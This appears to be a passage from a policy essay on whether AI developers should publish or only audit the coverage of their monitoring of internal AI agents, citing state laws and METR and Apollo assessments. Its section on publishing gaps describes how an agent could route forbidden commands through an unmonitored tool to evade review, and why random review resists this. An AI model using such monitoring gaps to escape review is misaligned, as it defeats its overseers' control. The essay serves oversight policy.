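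California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, so a deceptive coverage figure could be illegal. A developer does not break the law by publishing no coverage figure.

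New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The Paypers' summary, *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), lists published safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents among the Act's requirements, but no coverage figure. Incident reports can't substitute for one because a company can report only the incidents it discovers, so poor monitoring makes its record look better.

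Illinois's SB 315 may do more. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If a developer claims to monitor all its agents, an auditor would have good reason to ask for the counts that support the claim, though the public might not see them.

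### Publishing gaps or showing them only to auditors

Companies can raise the serious objection that publishing their gaps in coverage would help people or AI agents exploit them. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring partly depends on secrecy. Future models may learn about published gaps from their training data, and a dishonest employee could use the same information.

Publishing review percentages for broad groups of actions is fairly safe when review is random, but publishing the exact location of an unmonitored setting is not. Suppose a company announces that it reviews a random 40% of irreversible commands. An agent that issues three forbidden commands still has a 78% chance of having at least one reviewed, and it can't tell which. If the company instead announces that it never reviews commands from a particular tool, the agent can use that tool to avoid review.

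Companies can also disclose a gap after they have closed it. METR's public account of its work at OpenAI describes the monitoring system as it was on or before July 21, three months before publication. OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards. METR has not checked this, and publication could do harm if a fix fails. But even after a delay of a few months, readers would learn how much a company's past compliance figures left out.

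Showing the details only to auditors avoids most of the danger but leaves everyone else to rely on the auditors' judgement. The public information can be misleading. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could learn this only because METR could publish its conclusion.

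Auditors aren't always free to say what their reports leave out. Bot Mutiny reports that METR agreed in advance to publish only a brief account of its work at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential, and METR had no independent right to describe what was missing. The full report was 61 pages long, and METR's leadership received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted.

METR had better terms in a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the information could help other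 AI developers move faster. An auditor should record the reason for each redaction, because a redaction that hides an exploitable gap, unlike one that protects a trade secret, should be lifted once the gap is closed.

Apollo Research negotiated a similar right for its four-month assessment at OpenAI. The terms in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) let its team of six publicly explain the assessment's conditions and limits. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, examine the monitoring of internal agents and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. California's law also requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to describe, as far as it safely can, the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, and to keep the original for five years.

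Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Her argument is strong for such questions, but coverage is much easier to standardize. It is the number of verdicts divided by the number of actions, and an auditor with access to the logs can check both.

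Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results, partly on the model of auditing in other industries. The accountants' rule for items they can't test would fit this scheme. If a company claims 99% coverage but doesn't give the evaluator enough access to check, the evaluator should report the claim as unproved.

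On balance, a company should publish its totals, the share of actions reviewed in each broad group, its reasons for missing verdicts and its follow-up results. It can tell only auditors where any open gap is, but they should be free to disclose that the gap exists and how far it could change the compliance rate. At the hypothetical company, an auditor could reveal that 5% of all actions came from a setting that nobody monitors, without naming the setting. Readers would then know that the published rate could be wrong by up to five percentage points, but the disclosure wouldn't tell an agent where the gap is.
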